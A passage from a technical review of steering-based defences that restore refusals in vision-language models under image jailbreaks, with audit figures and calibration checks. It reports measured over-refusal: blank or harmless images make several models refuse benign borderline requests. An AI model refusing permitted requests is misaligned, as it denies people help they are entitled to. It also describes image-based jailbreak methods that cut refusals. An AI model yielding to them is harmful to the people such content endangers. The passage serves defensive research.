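5. It finds the part of $\mathbf{m}$ that lies along $\mathbf{s}$ and subtracts that part from the activation with the image.

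$$\mathbf{m} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{image}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{caption}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{image}} - \frac{\mathbf{m} \cdot \mathbf{s}}{\lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert^2}\, \mathbf{s}$$

Suppose the refusal direction is the first axis, the captioned prompt's activation is (4, 1), and the activation for the prompt with the image is (1, 5). The shift from the first to the second is (−3, 4). ShiftDC removes the −3 and keeps the 4, so the corrected activation is (4, 5).

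The first coordinate now always equals the caption's, because $\hat{\mathbf{x}} \cdot \mathbf{s} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{caption}} \cdot \mathbf{s}$. ShiftDC thus takes a prompt's position along the refusal direction from the caption and everything else from the image, so the only direction it stores is the text refusal direction. It can help even where the gap between harmful and harmless image prompts has shrunk, because the caption may state what makes the request harmful. A new language or subject would affect ShiftDC through the text refusal direction, and a new kind of image mainly through the caption.

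On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC cut the success rate of MM-SafetyBench attacks that use images of typed words from 69.3% to 39.7%. The rate fell from 70.3% to 6.4% for illegal activity, but only from 97.0% to 96.3% for health consultation, where the safe response is to decline to give professional advice. The model answered 90.0% of the health questions even as plain text, so there were few refusals to restore. Zou and colleagues had left health, law, finance and two political categories out of their calibration data for this reason. Scores on ordinary visual tasks hardly changed, and the share of harmless queries that the models judged unsafe rose by at most 1.6 points.

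Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, compared ShiftDC with their own defence and found that its results were uneven. On the same model, ShiftDC lowered the success rate of a typed-words attack from 75.5% to 8.2%, but that of an attack using generated pictures with small adversarial pixel changes only from 75.3% to 61.3%. They argue that captions lose such subtle changes. This can't be the full explanation, because ShiftDC did much better when the attack added typed words to the altered pictures (80.8% to 32.4%). Captioning also adds time. On another LLaVA model, the average response to a harmless query took 10.66 seconds with ShiftDC and 3.65 without it.

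### CMRM

CMRM, the defence that Liu and colleagues propose, needs neither captions nor a refusal direction. The developer runs each calibration prompt once as text and once with a blank or noisy image, and takes the difference between the two activations. The sample-level version uses each prompt's own difference. The dataset-level version uses a single vector for all prompts, the first principal component of the differences. In both, the software adds the difference back at the last token:

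$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{h}_{\text{text}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{blank}})$$

(A later equation in the paper subtracts this difference, which would push the activation further from the text, so one of the two signs is presumably a slip.)

With $\alpha$ near 1, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate fell from 61.5% to 5.4% with the single vector and to 3.2% with each prompt's own vector. Accuracy on a science test fell from 68.0% to about 66%. The method worked best when it changed all 32 layers, which left 4.3% of answers unsafe, compared with 16.9% when it changed only layers 5 to 24.

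Liu and colleagues also tested whether the vector works on prompts from a different source. They calibrated it on VLSafe's harmful requests and applied it to jailbreak prompts gathered from Reddit, Discord and other sites and paired with photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on these prompts fell from 21.5% to 6.1%, slightly below the 8.3% they got with a vector calibrated on a mixed set that included some of the jailbreak prompts. On ShareGPT4V, another vision-language model, the unsafe rate was 6.8% with the VLSafe vector and 3.8% with the mixed one, compared with 19.3% without a defence. So a direction that captures the effect of an image worked well on requests from another source. The test didn't involve a new language, and the pictures in both collections were benign.

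### The design of the 2026 audit

CMRM and ShiftDC each came with their own tests on a handful of models. The audit by Yin and colleagues, from July 2026, put several directions through one procedure. It covers five models (LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B) at an early, a middle and a late layer each, which makes 15 combinations. The harmful prompts come from eleven attack settings in four public collections, with 47 to 65 test prompts per combination. In the main experiment, half the prompts went into calibration and the other half into testing. There were five candidate defences:

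- subtracting the image-conditioning direction
- subtracting a direction from text prompts alone, estimated by contrasting refused with answered ones ("CMRM-like")
- subtracting an attack-specific direction, the average shift from attack images minus the average shift from benign ones ("ShiftDC-like")
- telling the model in writing to ignore the image
- subtracting a random direction, as a control.

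The labels "CMRM-like" and "ShiftDC-like" are misleading. Published CMRM contrasts text with blank or noisy images, so its closest match in the audit is the image-conditioning direction. ShiftDC, at least in its first version, corrects each prompt along the text refusal direction by an amount derived from a caption. The audit's version subtracts one fixed direction and needs attack images to estimate it. The results therefore compare directions and don't rank the two published methods. The audit leaves out *VLM-GUARD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) because its trained weights aren't public. That defence is based on the claim that a gap between image and text representations makes harmful queries harder to distinguish from harmless ones.

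The main candidate uses the same subtraction as before, with $B$ marking a shift that a benign image causes:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}(x) = \mathbf{h}(x) - \alpha\,\lVert \Delta\mathbf{h}^{B}(x) \rVert\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

The random control subtracts a vector of the same length in a new random direction for each prompt. Without this control, a rise in refusals might only show that a large disturbance at that layer changes the output.

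Read literally, the formula requires running the user's prompt with both the user's image and a benign one. But Yin and colleagues describe only one extra run at inference, with no image, so they probably measure the shift using the user's image.

### What the subtraction restores

The shifts from different prompts point in similar directions. In all 15 combinations, every prompt's shift had a positive cosine with the average shift. The average shifts from attack and benign images also had similar directions, with cosines from 0.75 to 0.99, so most of the average shift comes from attaching any image.

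Yin and colleagues also say that the size of the shift along this direction distinguishes attack images from benign ones, but their measurements support this only weakly. A detector that uses only the position along the direction has an average AUROC of 0.66 and does worse than chance in two combinations. A detector that uses the whole activation averages 0.988 and does equally well after they remove the image-conditioning direction, so nearly all the information that separates the two kinds of image is available elsewhere in the activation.

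The headline result comes from layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 63 test prompts:

| Condition | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Text only | 1.000 |
| With the attack image | 0.159 |
| Image-conditioning direction subtracted | 0.619 |
| Random direction subtracted | 0.159 |

In counts, refusals rose from 10 prompts to 39, and the random control left them at 10.

The subtraction does this without bringing the activation close to its text-only position. At this layer, attack prompts lay an average of 20.1 units from their text-only positions, and their shifts had an average cosine of 0.62 with the stored direction. Subtracting a vector along that direction, as long as the shift, would leave about $\sqrt{2(1 - 0.62)} = 0.87$ of the distance, or 17.5 units. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a fairly small part of what the image changes.

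In 13 of the 15 combinations, the direction beat the random control by more than sampling error would explain. The two exceptions were both early layers, and early layers gained little in most models. These are the gains in refusal rate over the undefended model, in percentage points:

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.2 | 46.0 | 69.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.2 | 28.0 | 53.8 |
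| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3 | 23.1 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 6.2 | 52.1 | 79.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 29.2 | 68.8 | 70.2 |

The random control changed refusals by between −8.3 and +3.1 points. The direction still passes in 11 of the 15 comparisons under a stricter test that corrects for their number. Refusals also rose in each of the four attack collections.

### Three problems with the figures

Yin and colleagues kept only prompts that the model had refused as text, so the text-only rate had to be 1.000. The 0.619 is therefore a share of text refusals. In a language where the model refuses only 10% of harmful requests as text, it would amount to about 6% of all harmful requests.

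This rule also makes some attacks hard to interpret. In MM-SafetyBench, the harm is often only in the picture, and the text is something like "How to make this product?" Without the picture, nothing in that question calls for a refusal. Zou and colleagues solved this by adding a caption, but Yin and colleagues don't explain what their text-only version contained.

The second problem is that the 0.619 did not recur. In the run that compares all five defences, the same subtraction on the same model and layer gives 0.349. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the test set, which in this run mixes calibration prompts with held-out ones. This is strange, because a direction should work at least as well on the prompts it came from. The rates without a defence and with the random control are both 0.159 again, and all three figures fit a set of 63 prompts (22 of 63 is 0.349), the same size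 as before. A smaller run that varied the strength gives 0.325 at the standard setting. Across all 15 combinations, the average gain is 40.8 points in the main experiment but 21.9 in the comparison run. The direction beats the control in both runs, but a developer can't tell from the audit which gain to expect.

The third concerns accuracy on ordinary questions. Yin and colleagues tested each defence on 98 multiple-choice questions about Chinese cultural images and 190 general ones in English. In all 30 rows of results, the image-conditioning direction and the text-only direction have the same accuracy to three decimals. Yet the two directions differ, since their cosine never exceeds 0.65 and they give different refusal rates in most combinations. Chance is a poor explanation for the identical accuracies, because the random control matches the image-conditioning direction in only 11 of the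 30 rows, and the attack-specific direction matches it in only 8.

The paper doesn't explain the agreement. It notes that the two defences would coincide if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.999, but reports that this never happens. The most likely cause is an error, such as code that applied one direction twice or a column copied by mistake. If so, at least one of the two defences has no valid accuracy figures.

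The agreement also contradicts one of the paper's main claims, that the image-conditioning direction is the only candidate whose accuracy loss stays within measurement noise in every model family. By the paper's own figures, the text-only direction does equally well. In the accuracy tests, the subtraction was also scaled by the average shift in the calibration set instead of each prompt's own shift, so the defence tested differs slightly from the one in the formula.

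### No defence wins everywhere

These are the refusal rates at the late layer of each model in the comparison run, in per cent, with the average gain over all 15 combinations in the last row:

| Model | No defence | Image-conditioning | Text-only direction | Attack-specific | "Ignore the image" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 52.3 | 33.8 | 70.8 | 27.7 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5 | 36.9 | 47.7 | 76.9 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
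| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3 | 64.6 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 66.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 52.1 | 89.6 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 21.3 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 76.6 | 23.4 |
| Average gain, all 15 | | +21.9 | +17.1 | +25.9 | +26.7 | −1.0 |

At these layers, the image-conditioning direction never produces the highest refusal rate, though it comes within about two points of it on Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. The attack-specific direction produces the highest rate on three models but does poorly on Pixtral, where it lowers refusals at the early layer.

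The written instruction has the best average gain, but only in an emphatic wording that opens with "[CRITICAL SYSTEM]". A plain request to ignore the image gained about 8 points on average. On Pixtral, the emphatic wording raised refusals by 52 to 63 points, while the plain one had almost no effect. Telling the model to ignore the image can also make the image useless, and the instruction lowered Pixtral's accuracy on the Chinese questions by about 4 points.

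For each defence, Yin and colleagues count the combinations, out of 15, in which no other defence does better on both refusals and accuracy. The count is 9 for the instruction, 7 each for the image-conditioning and attack-specific directions, and 2 for the text-only direction. The random control also gets 2, because it happened to raise Pixtral's accuracy by 3 or 4 points on 98 questions, so small differences in these counts are weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

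The subtraction pushes every prompt with an image towards refusal, so the model could start to decline harmless but alarming requests, such as a question about a photograph of a wound. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure this either, and the audit has no other test for it.

### Overlap with the text refusal direction

The image-conditioning direction and the text refusal direction come from different contrasts, but they overlap. Across all 15 combinations, their cosine similarity averaged 0.35 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.65.

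A refusal direction normally points from harmless to harmful prompts, and an image moves activations the other way, so the cosine between the two should be negative. Yin and colleagues evidently use the reverse orientation, since they describe both directions as running from refusal to compliance, and subtracting theirs made the models refuse more.

A cosine of 0.35 is a modest overlap, since the refusal direction accounts for about 12% of the squared length of the image-conditioning direction ($0.35^2$). The overlap could still account for much of the subtraction's effect. A subtraction 20 units long would move the activation about 7 units towards refusal, and the rest of the movement would be at right angles to the refusal direction.

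The statistical evidence for the overlap is weaker than it looks. Yin and colleagues calculate that all 15 cosines would be positive by chance about 3 times in 100,000. This assumes the cosines are independent, but they come from three layers in each of five models, and layers of the same model share a residual stream. Counting each model once gives a probability of 1 in 32. Yin and colleagues also report that the cosines are 15 to 25 times what random vectors would give. That is a weak test, because real activations vary much more along some axes than others, and two unrelated activation differences can easily share those axes.

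Experiments that change the model's behaviour give better evidence. Jiang and colleagues propose a defence that reduces the weight of individual image tokens until the activation moves towards the harmful side of a refusal direction. They estimate this direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the defence lowered the success rate of the attack with altered pixels from 75.3% to 2.4%. So a direction estimated without any images can still guide a defence when an image is attached.

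Subtracting the image-conditioning direction may work mainly through its overlap with the refusal direction. If so, the defence will weaken in any new language or subject where refusal depends on a different direction, even if images still move the activations exactly as before. Re-estimating the average effect of images would not reveal the weakening.

### Moving the direction to another model

Yin and colleagues also took the image-conditioning direction from one model and subtracted it in another. This requires activations with the same number of dimensions, which left only LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, with 5,120 each. At the three matched layers, the cosines between the two models' directions were between 0.007 and 0.038. With 20 attack prompts per test, these were the refusal rates, in per cent:

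| Model under attack | Layer | No defence | Its own direction | The other model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 10 | 30 | 90 | 15 |
| Pixtral-12B | 20 | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Pixtral-12B | 30 | 15 | 70 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 30 | 40 | 55 | 40 |

The borrowed direction never helped, and on Pixtral it may have done harm, though 20 prompts are too few to be sure.

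Yin and colleagues conclude that the direction is strongly specific to the architecture. The practical advice to calibrate each model separately is sound, but the experiment can't show that the two models handle images differently. Separately trained models don't share a coordinate system, so even if an image had the same effect in both, the raw vectors would probably be close to perpendicular, as two random vectors with this many entries are. A fairer test would first translate the direction from one model's coordinates into the other's, as Kim and Han did for text refusal directions using shared reference prompts.

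## Does the style of the image matter?

Some vision-language models refuse more or less often depending on how a picture looks, even when the picture has nothing to do with the request. No published study appears to have estimated the image-conditioning direction separately for photographs, drawings and pictures of text, so we don't know whether style also moves that direction.

An image's style includes its colour, its size and the kind of picture it is, such as a photograph, a drawing, a generated picture or rendered text (writing saved as an image). Style is separate from what the picture depicts, so a photograph and a sketch of the same kitchen differ only in style. The distinction is less clear for rendered text, because the words can themselves be a request.

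### A blank image and harmless requests

The best-controlled experiment is in *The Uncontrolled Variable* by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind REACT. They sent models the same 100 requests, worded identically, with and without a plain white image. Every request used the same image file, so the image carried no information about any particular request. They ran both conditions in one job and compared the responses to each request across the two conditions, because the commercial models can respond differently when the same prompt is repeated.

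The canvas changed the refusal rate on neutral instructions by at most 2 percentage points in three of four commercial models. It had a much larger effect on borderline prompts, which are harmless but sound alarming. The refusal rate for these rose from 12 to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12 to 46% in GPT-4o mini and from 11 to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but did not rise in Gemini 2.5 Flash (16 to 13%).

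These borderline prompts covered only deception and harassment, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 prompts from ten categories, including privacy, self-harm and violence. Refusals rose by 52 percentage points in Claude, 36 in GPT-4o mini and 35 in Flash-Lite. The worst case was Claude on deception, where refusals rose from 7% to 87%.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, separate safety refusals from those in which the model says that the picture doesn't contain the answer. A blank canvas could cause the second kind of refusal. That probably explains little of the increase, since the models still answered nearly all neutral instructions that came with the same canvas. Flash-Lite may be a partial exception, because its refusals of neutral instructions rose from 1% to 14%.

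Telling the model to disregard the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in refusals. The canvas alone had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the canvas and the instruction together raised its refusals from 15 to 47%. Zhang and colleagues then tested that model without an image. Refusals rose from 14 to 24% when they told it to respond to the text of the request, and to 40% when they added that any attached file was a placeholder.

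This matters for the written "ignore the image" defence, which had the best average gain in the audit by Yin and colleagues. Some of that gain may come from mentioning an attachment rather than from weakening the image's influence. If so, the instruction could also make a model refuse more harmless requests, an effect the audit didn't measure.

### Colour, size and drawn content

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model is merely more careful whenever a user attaches a picture, in which case it shouldn't matter which meaningless picture it is. They changed one property at a time. The table gives refusal rates on the borderline prompts, in per cent, calculated from the changes they report. The caption is a typed sentence about a mountain landscape, and the drawing shows a rabbit.

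| Attached image (pixels) | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 11 | 11 | 18 |
| White, 512 × 512 | 44 | 34 | 49 | 13 |
| Grey, 512 × 512 | 46 | 47 | not run | 18 |
| Black, 512 × 512 | 40 | 56 | not run | 19 |
| White, 1536 × 1536 | 46 | 35 | not run | 15 |
| White, 1024 × 141 | 42 | 38 | 43 | 12 |
| Caption, 1024 × 141 | 43 | 68 | 71 | 26 |
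| Line drawing | 44 | 64 | not run | 27 |

GPT-4o mini refuses more often when given any picture, and its refusal rate hardly varies between pictures. Flash-Lite's refusal rate depends heavily on the details of the image. It was 22 points higher with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size, and 30 points higher with the caption than with a blank strip of the same size. The caption raised Claude's refusal rate by 28 points. None of the changes in Gemini 2.5 Flash is statistically significant.

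In a separate run, Flash-Lite refused 63% of the borderline prompts with the line drawing and 34% with a blank canvas. Claude refused slightly fewer with the drawing (58%) than with the blank (64%), but the two images differed in size. When Zhang and colleagues used three drawings and a blank canvas, all the same size, Claude refused 67 to 74% with the drawings and 47% with the blank. The blank in the earlier run was larger (1024 × 768) and led to more refusals, so size may affect Claude's refusals too, although no single run included both canvases.

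Using several drawings and captions also reduces the risk that one odd file caused the result. In Claude and Flash-Lite, each of the three drawings and three captions raised refusals well above those for the matching blank. This check doesn't work for colour, because every plain black image of a given size is the same file.

The clearest effect of size is in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that refused 54% of the borderline prompts without an image. With white canvases 256, 512 and 1536 pixels wide, it refused 73, 76 and 86%. The model turns larger images into more tokens, here 64, 256 and 2,304, so the longer input could have caused the increase. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with neutral text of roughly the same number of tokens. The model then refused 47, 50 and 54%, never more than without padding. In the direct comparison they highlight, the largest and smallest canvases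 differ by 16 points, against 13 in the white-canvas figures above. Refusals also rose with size for grey and black canvases, and colour changed the rate by only 3 to 7 points at any given size.

Colour can also carry meaning. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem in which a red circle on part of a picture led to a refusal rate of 73.1%, compared with 41.8% for a white circle in the same place. Red is a common warning sign, so this difference involves meaning as well as appearance.

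All of these results are refusal rates. Zhang and colleagues did not examine activations, so they can't show whether a black canvas moves a prompt further along the refusal direction than a white one, or whether it changes the image-conditioning direction at all.

### Why images raise refusals in some models and lower them in others

The defences in the previous section exist because images make models answer harmful requests. It may seem odd, then, that a blank image makes models refuse harmless ones. Part of the explanation is that the effect has opposite signs in different models, as Zhang and colleagues found by attaching a blank canvas to both kinds of request. Each cell gives the percentage without the canvas, then with it:

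| Model | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 → 0 | 12 → 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 1 | 12 → 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 5 | 11 → 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 → 13 | 16 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 → 1 | 53 → 82 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 → 2 | 48 → 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 → 7 | 38 → 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48 → 81 | 4 → 2 |
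| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37 → 76 | 10 → 2 |

The canvas made Claude, GPT-4o mini and Flash-Lite more cautious with both harmful and harmless requests. It made Pixtral and LLaVA-1.5 much less cautious with harmful requests. LLaVA also refused fewer harmless requests, though that change isn't significant after correction for the number of tests. An offset along the refusal direction, common to both kinds of request, would produce these patterns if it pointed towards refusal in the first group of models and away from it in the second, but this is only an inference from the models' behaviour.

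LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral are also two of the four model families in the audit, and much of the earlier work on these defences used LLaVA-1.5. The defences were therefore developed largely on models in which images weaken refusal. In a model like Qwen3-VL-8B, where a blank image strengthens refusal, subtracting the average effect of an image might make the model refuse less, but nobody seems to have tried this.

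A blank canvas hardly affected Qwen2.5-VL, so the mere presence of an image doesn't explain why the model refused only about a third of the harmful prompts with an image in the audit. Yin and colleagues used attack images rather than blank ones. They also used only prompts that the model refused as plain text, so adding an image couldn't raise the refusal rate.

It is unclear why an image raises refusals in some models and lowers them in others. Company hosting doesn't explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B, Pixtral and LLaVA on their own machines with no extra safety filter and still got opposite results. The size of the effect also varies between successive versions of one family. The canvas raised refusals of borderline prompts by 8 points in Qwen2-VL-7B, 1 point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 28 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, though Qwen2-VL-7B already refused 72% without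 an image and so had less room to rise. The wording of the request may also matter. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the canvas reduced harmful answers to plainly worded requests from 17% to 7%, but harmful answers to requests written as computer code rose from 63% to 73%, a change just short of statistical significance.

### Photographs, generated pictures and rendered text

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, come closest to a direct comparison of styles. They combined 472 harmful requests with several kinds of image and tested ten models. The harmless photographs came from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The harmful pictures came from MM-SafetyBench or an image generator, and the rendered text was standard, handwritten or in the style of a poster. These are the refusal rates when the user also typed the harmful request in full, in per cent:

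| Model | No image | Blank | Harmless photo | Harmful picture | Rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 76.9 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
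| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 91.5 | 81.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 67.8 |

Every model refused more often with a harmless photograph than with a blank image, though usually by only a point or two. Developers who calibrate with blank images, as in CMRM, may therefore measure a somewhat different effect from that of their users' photographs. The photograph never lowered refusals by more than 2 points compared with no image. Most of the models already refused over 90% of these requests without an image, which left little room for increases.

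Style made a bigger difference when the typed text was neutral and only the image was harmful. Li and colleagues asked the models to list the steps of the activity in the image. On average, the models refused 65% of the time when the image showed the harmful activity and 88% when it contained the request in writing. All ten models refused more often with the written request. Style doesn't explain the whole difference, since writing can state exactly an intention that a picture may leave open. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text a model can read, whether the user typed it or it appears in the image.

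Harmful images also made the models refuse unrelated harmless questions. The models refused 1 to 6% of these questions without an image, 4 to 42% with a harmful picture, and 11 to 60% with an image of harmful text. The text caused more refusals than the picture in eight models, but fewer in the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B.

Adding a rendered copy of a harmful typed request slightly reduces refusals in most models. When the typed question is harmless, the same rendered text is the only sign of harm, and it makes the models refuse more. *Text2VLM* (2025), which converts text-only safety tests into tests with rendered text, also found that open models were less safe with text in images than with equivalent plain text. Those models often misread the images, so a response that looks safe may only mean that the model couldn't read the request.

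Neither study gives results for cartoons or compares a photograph with a sketch of the same scene. Li and colleagues included three kinds of lettering, but their main results combine all three into one figure.

In one test, the style of training images seemed to matter little. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), which trains models on threatening images to make them more cautious, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on 50 images in each of 12 styles. FigStep attacks then succeeded 11.2 to 13.7% of the time, whatever the training style. But FigStep consists of pictures of text, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle other kinds of images. The method also retrains the model instead of steering it along a direction.

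### Results by attack collection in the audit

Yin and colleagues do break down their results by attack collection. These are the refusal rates, pooled over all 15 combinations of model and layer, with and without the image-conditioning direction subtracted:

| Collection | Prompts | With image | Direction subtracted | Refusal recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 171 | 0.409 | 0.655 | +0.246 |
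| HADES | 99 | 0.313 | 0.515 | +0.202 |
| JailBreakV | 207 | 0.440 | 0.700 | +0.261 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 410 | 0.046 | 0.220 | +0.173 |

The random control stayed within 0.014 of the undefended rate in every collection. MM-SafetyBench had the smallest recovery even though it had the most missing refusals to restore. The subtraction restored about 18% of them, compared with 29% in HADES, 42% in FigStep and 46% in JailBreakV.

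This table doesn't show whether the direction works on unseen image styles, because the calibration prompts came from the same four collections as the test prompts. The collections look different from one another (FigStep uses pictures of text, for example, and HADES uses generated pictures), but all of them were represented in the calibration set. The pooled recovery is about 0.21, which matches the audit's comparison run, where the test set included some of the calibration prompts. Testing an unseen style would require leaving it out of the calibration set.

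The collections also differ in subject, and in MM-SafetyBench the harmful content is often only in the image, so its lower recovery can't be attributed to style.

### How style could affect a stored direction

The audit gives some reason to expect the image-conditioning direction to be fairly stable across styles. As the previous section reported, the average shifts from benign and attack images had cosines of 0.75 to 0.99 with each other, although the two sets differed in content and probably in style. A new style might rotate the direction by a similar amount, which would be negligible at a cosine of 0.99 but sizeable at 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees. But averaging over mixed attack images can hide differences between their styles.

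Image size could cause problems even if the refusal direction stays the same. If larger images shift activations further, a gate that opens when the shift exceeds the calibration median would open more often for high-resolution screenshots than for the small photographs used to calibrate it. This would be most likely in models that turn larger images into more tokens, but Zhang and colleagues note that most deployed systems use a fixed number of tokens for every image.

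Style could also affect whether the model recognizes a harmful picture, which is separate from the average effect of attaching one. Li and colleagues found that about 5 directions captured how the models handled harmful text, while harmful images needed at least 50. A single stored direction is therefore less likely to cover all the ways a picture can be harmful.

*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (Karamat, Hassan and Chamon, 2026) estimated a direction from safe to unsafe pictures inside the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, the component that turns an image into vectors. This direction differs from both the refusal direction and the image-conditioning direction. Without any intervention, the model refused 26 to 32% of difficult safe images from a collection of unsafe and borderline pictures, but none of the ordinary web images. The two groups differ in content and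 perhaps in style, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

In another test, Karamat and colleagues reduced the activations in an early part of the vision encoder by 10%, and the model refused all of the ordinary web images. Changing a picture's brightness, contrast or size might also affect refusals without changing what the picture means, if it alters these activations in a similar way. The researchers did not vary the pictures themselves.

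## How can a defender tell that the calibration no longer fits?

A defender can detect most cases where the calibration no longer fits by tracking how new prompts score on the stored direction and by testing the defence on a few dozen labelled prompts from the new language, domain or image style. Measuring the angle between a newly estimated direction and the old one is less reliable, because two small samples can give quite different estimates of the same direction.

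### A low cosine may be only noise

Suppose the true gap between the harmful and harmless averages has length $g$, and a developer estimates the direction from $n$ prompts per class. If $V$ is the total variance within a class, which is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, each class average has a random error with a mean squared length of $V/n$. The error in the difference between the two averages has a mean squared length of $2V/n$.

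When the variance is spread over many dimensions, the errors in two independent estimates are nearly at right angles to each other and to the true direction. The dot product of the two estimates is therefore about $g^2$, and each has a squared length of about $g^2 + 2V/n$. The expected cosine between them is roughly

$$\cos \approx \frac{g^2}{g^2 + 2V/n}$$

As an illustration, take $V = 100$, as if the earlier worked example had 100 coordinates, each with a variance of 1. These are the expected cosines for the original gap and the shrunken one:

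| Prompts per class | Gap of 4 | Gap of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 128 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 512 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

With 128 prompts per class and a gap of 1.6, two estimates of the same direction are typically about 52 degrees apart. If English (gap of 4) and a weakly separated language (gap of 1.6) share the same true direction, the expected cosine between their estimates is still only $\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.62} = 0.75$, so the direction appears to have rotated when only the gap has shrunk.

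The developer can tell how much of this is noise by splitting the new prompts in half, estimating a direction from each half, and taking the cosine $c$ between the two. Each half has only $n/2$ prompts per class, so $c$ understates the stability of the full estimate, which is about $2c/(1+c)$. With the gap of 1.6 and 128 prompts, $c$ is about 0.45, which gives a stability of 0.62 for the full estimate.

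The developer can then correct the cosine between the old and new directions by dividing it by the square root of the product of their stabilities. In the example, an observed cosine of 0.75 becomes 1, which gives no sign that the direction has turned, while 0.45 becomes 0.6, which suggests that it has. The correction is unreliable when either stability is close to zero.

Bootstrap resampling repeatedly draws samples of the same size from the original prompts, with replacement, and estimates a direction from each. This makes a direction look more stable than it is, because all the resamples share the original sample's error. Even with no gap, two bootstrap directions have an expected cosine of about 0.5, while directions estimated from two separate halves of the prompts have an average cosine of about 0. If the average cosine between bootstrap directions is $b$, the stability is about $2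 - 1/b$.

Ivanova bootstrapped her compliance rates and silhouette scores but not her cosines, so we can't tell how much of the near-zero cosine between Bashkir and English is noise. Bashkir's silhouette score was only 0.046, compared with 0.356 for English, and such weak separation is likely to give a noisy direction. The bootstrap also seems to have biased the silhouette scores upwards. The measured Bashkir score is almost at the bottom of its interval, which runs from 0.045 to 0.061, probably because resampling duplicates some prompts and a prompt has zero distance from its own copy.

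### Four checks, starting with the cheapest

| Check | Labels it needs | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmless traffic | none, if nearly all traffic is harmless | a common offset, or a wider spread |
| Separation on a small labelled set | harmful and harmless prompts of the new kind | a gap that has shrunk, turned or moved to another layer, without showing which |
| Stability of the direction | more of the same, split into parts | which of these three has happened |
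| Paired behavioural test | the same kinds of prompts, plus a judgement of each answer | whether steering still changes refusal |

In most deployments nearly all prompts are harmless, so the median score of all Thai prompts is roughly the median for harmless ones. A developer can detect an offset quickly by comparing it with the harmless median in the calibration set. The offset in the worked example was 1.5 standard deviations, which is large compared with the standard error of 0.1 standard deviations for an average of 100 prompts.

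The developer should also track how often the gate opens, which depends on the highest scores rather than the middle of the range. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a linear classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on datasets left out of training. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.4% of the general instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of ordinary Enron emails. In live traffic, a rise like this could also mean that more users are sending harmful requests, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged prompts.

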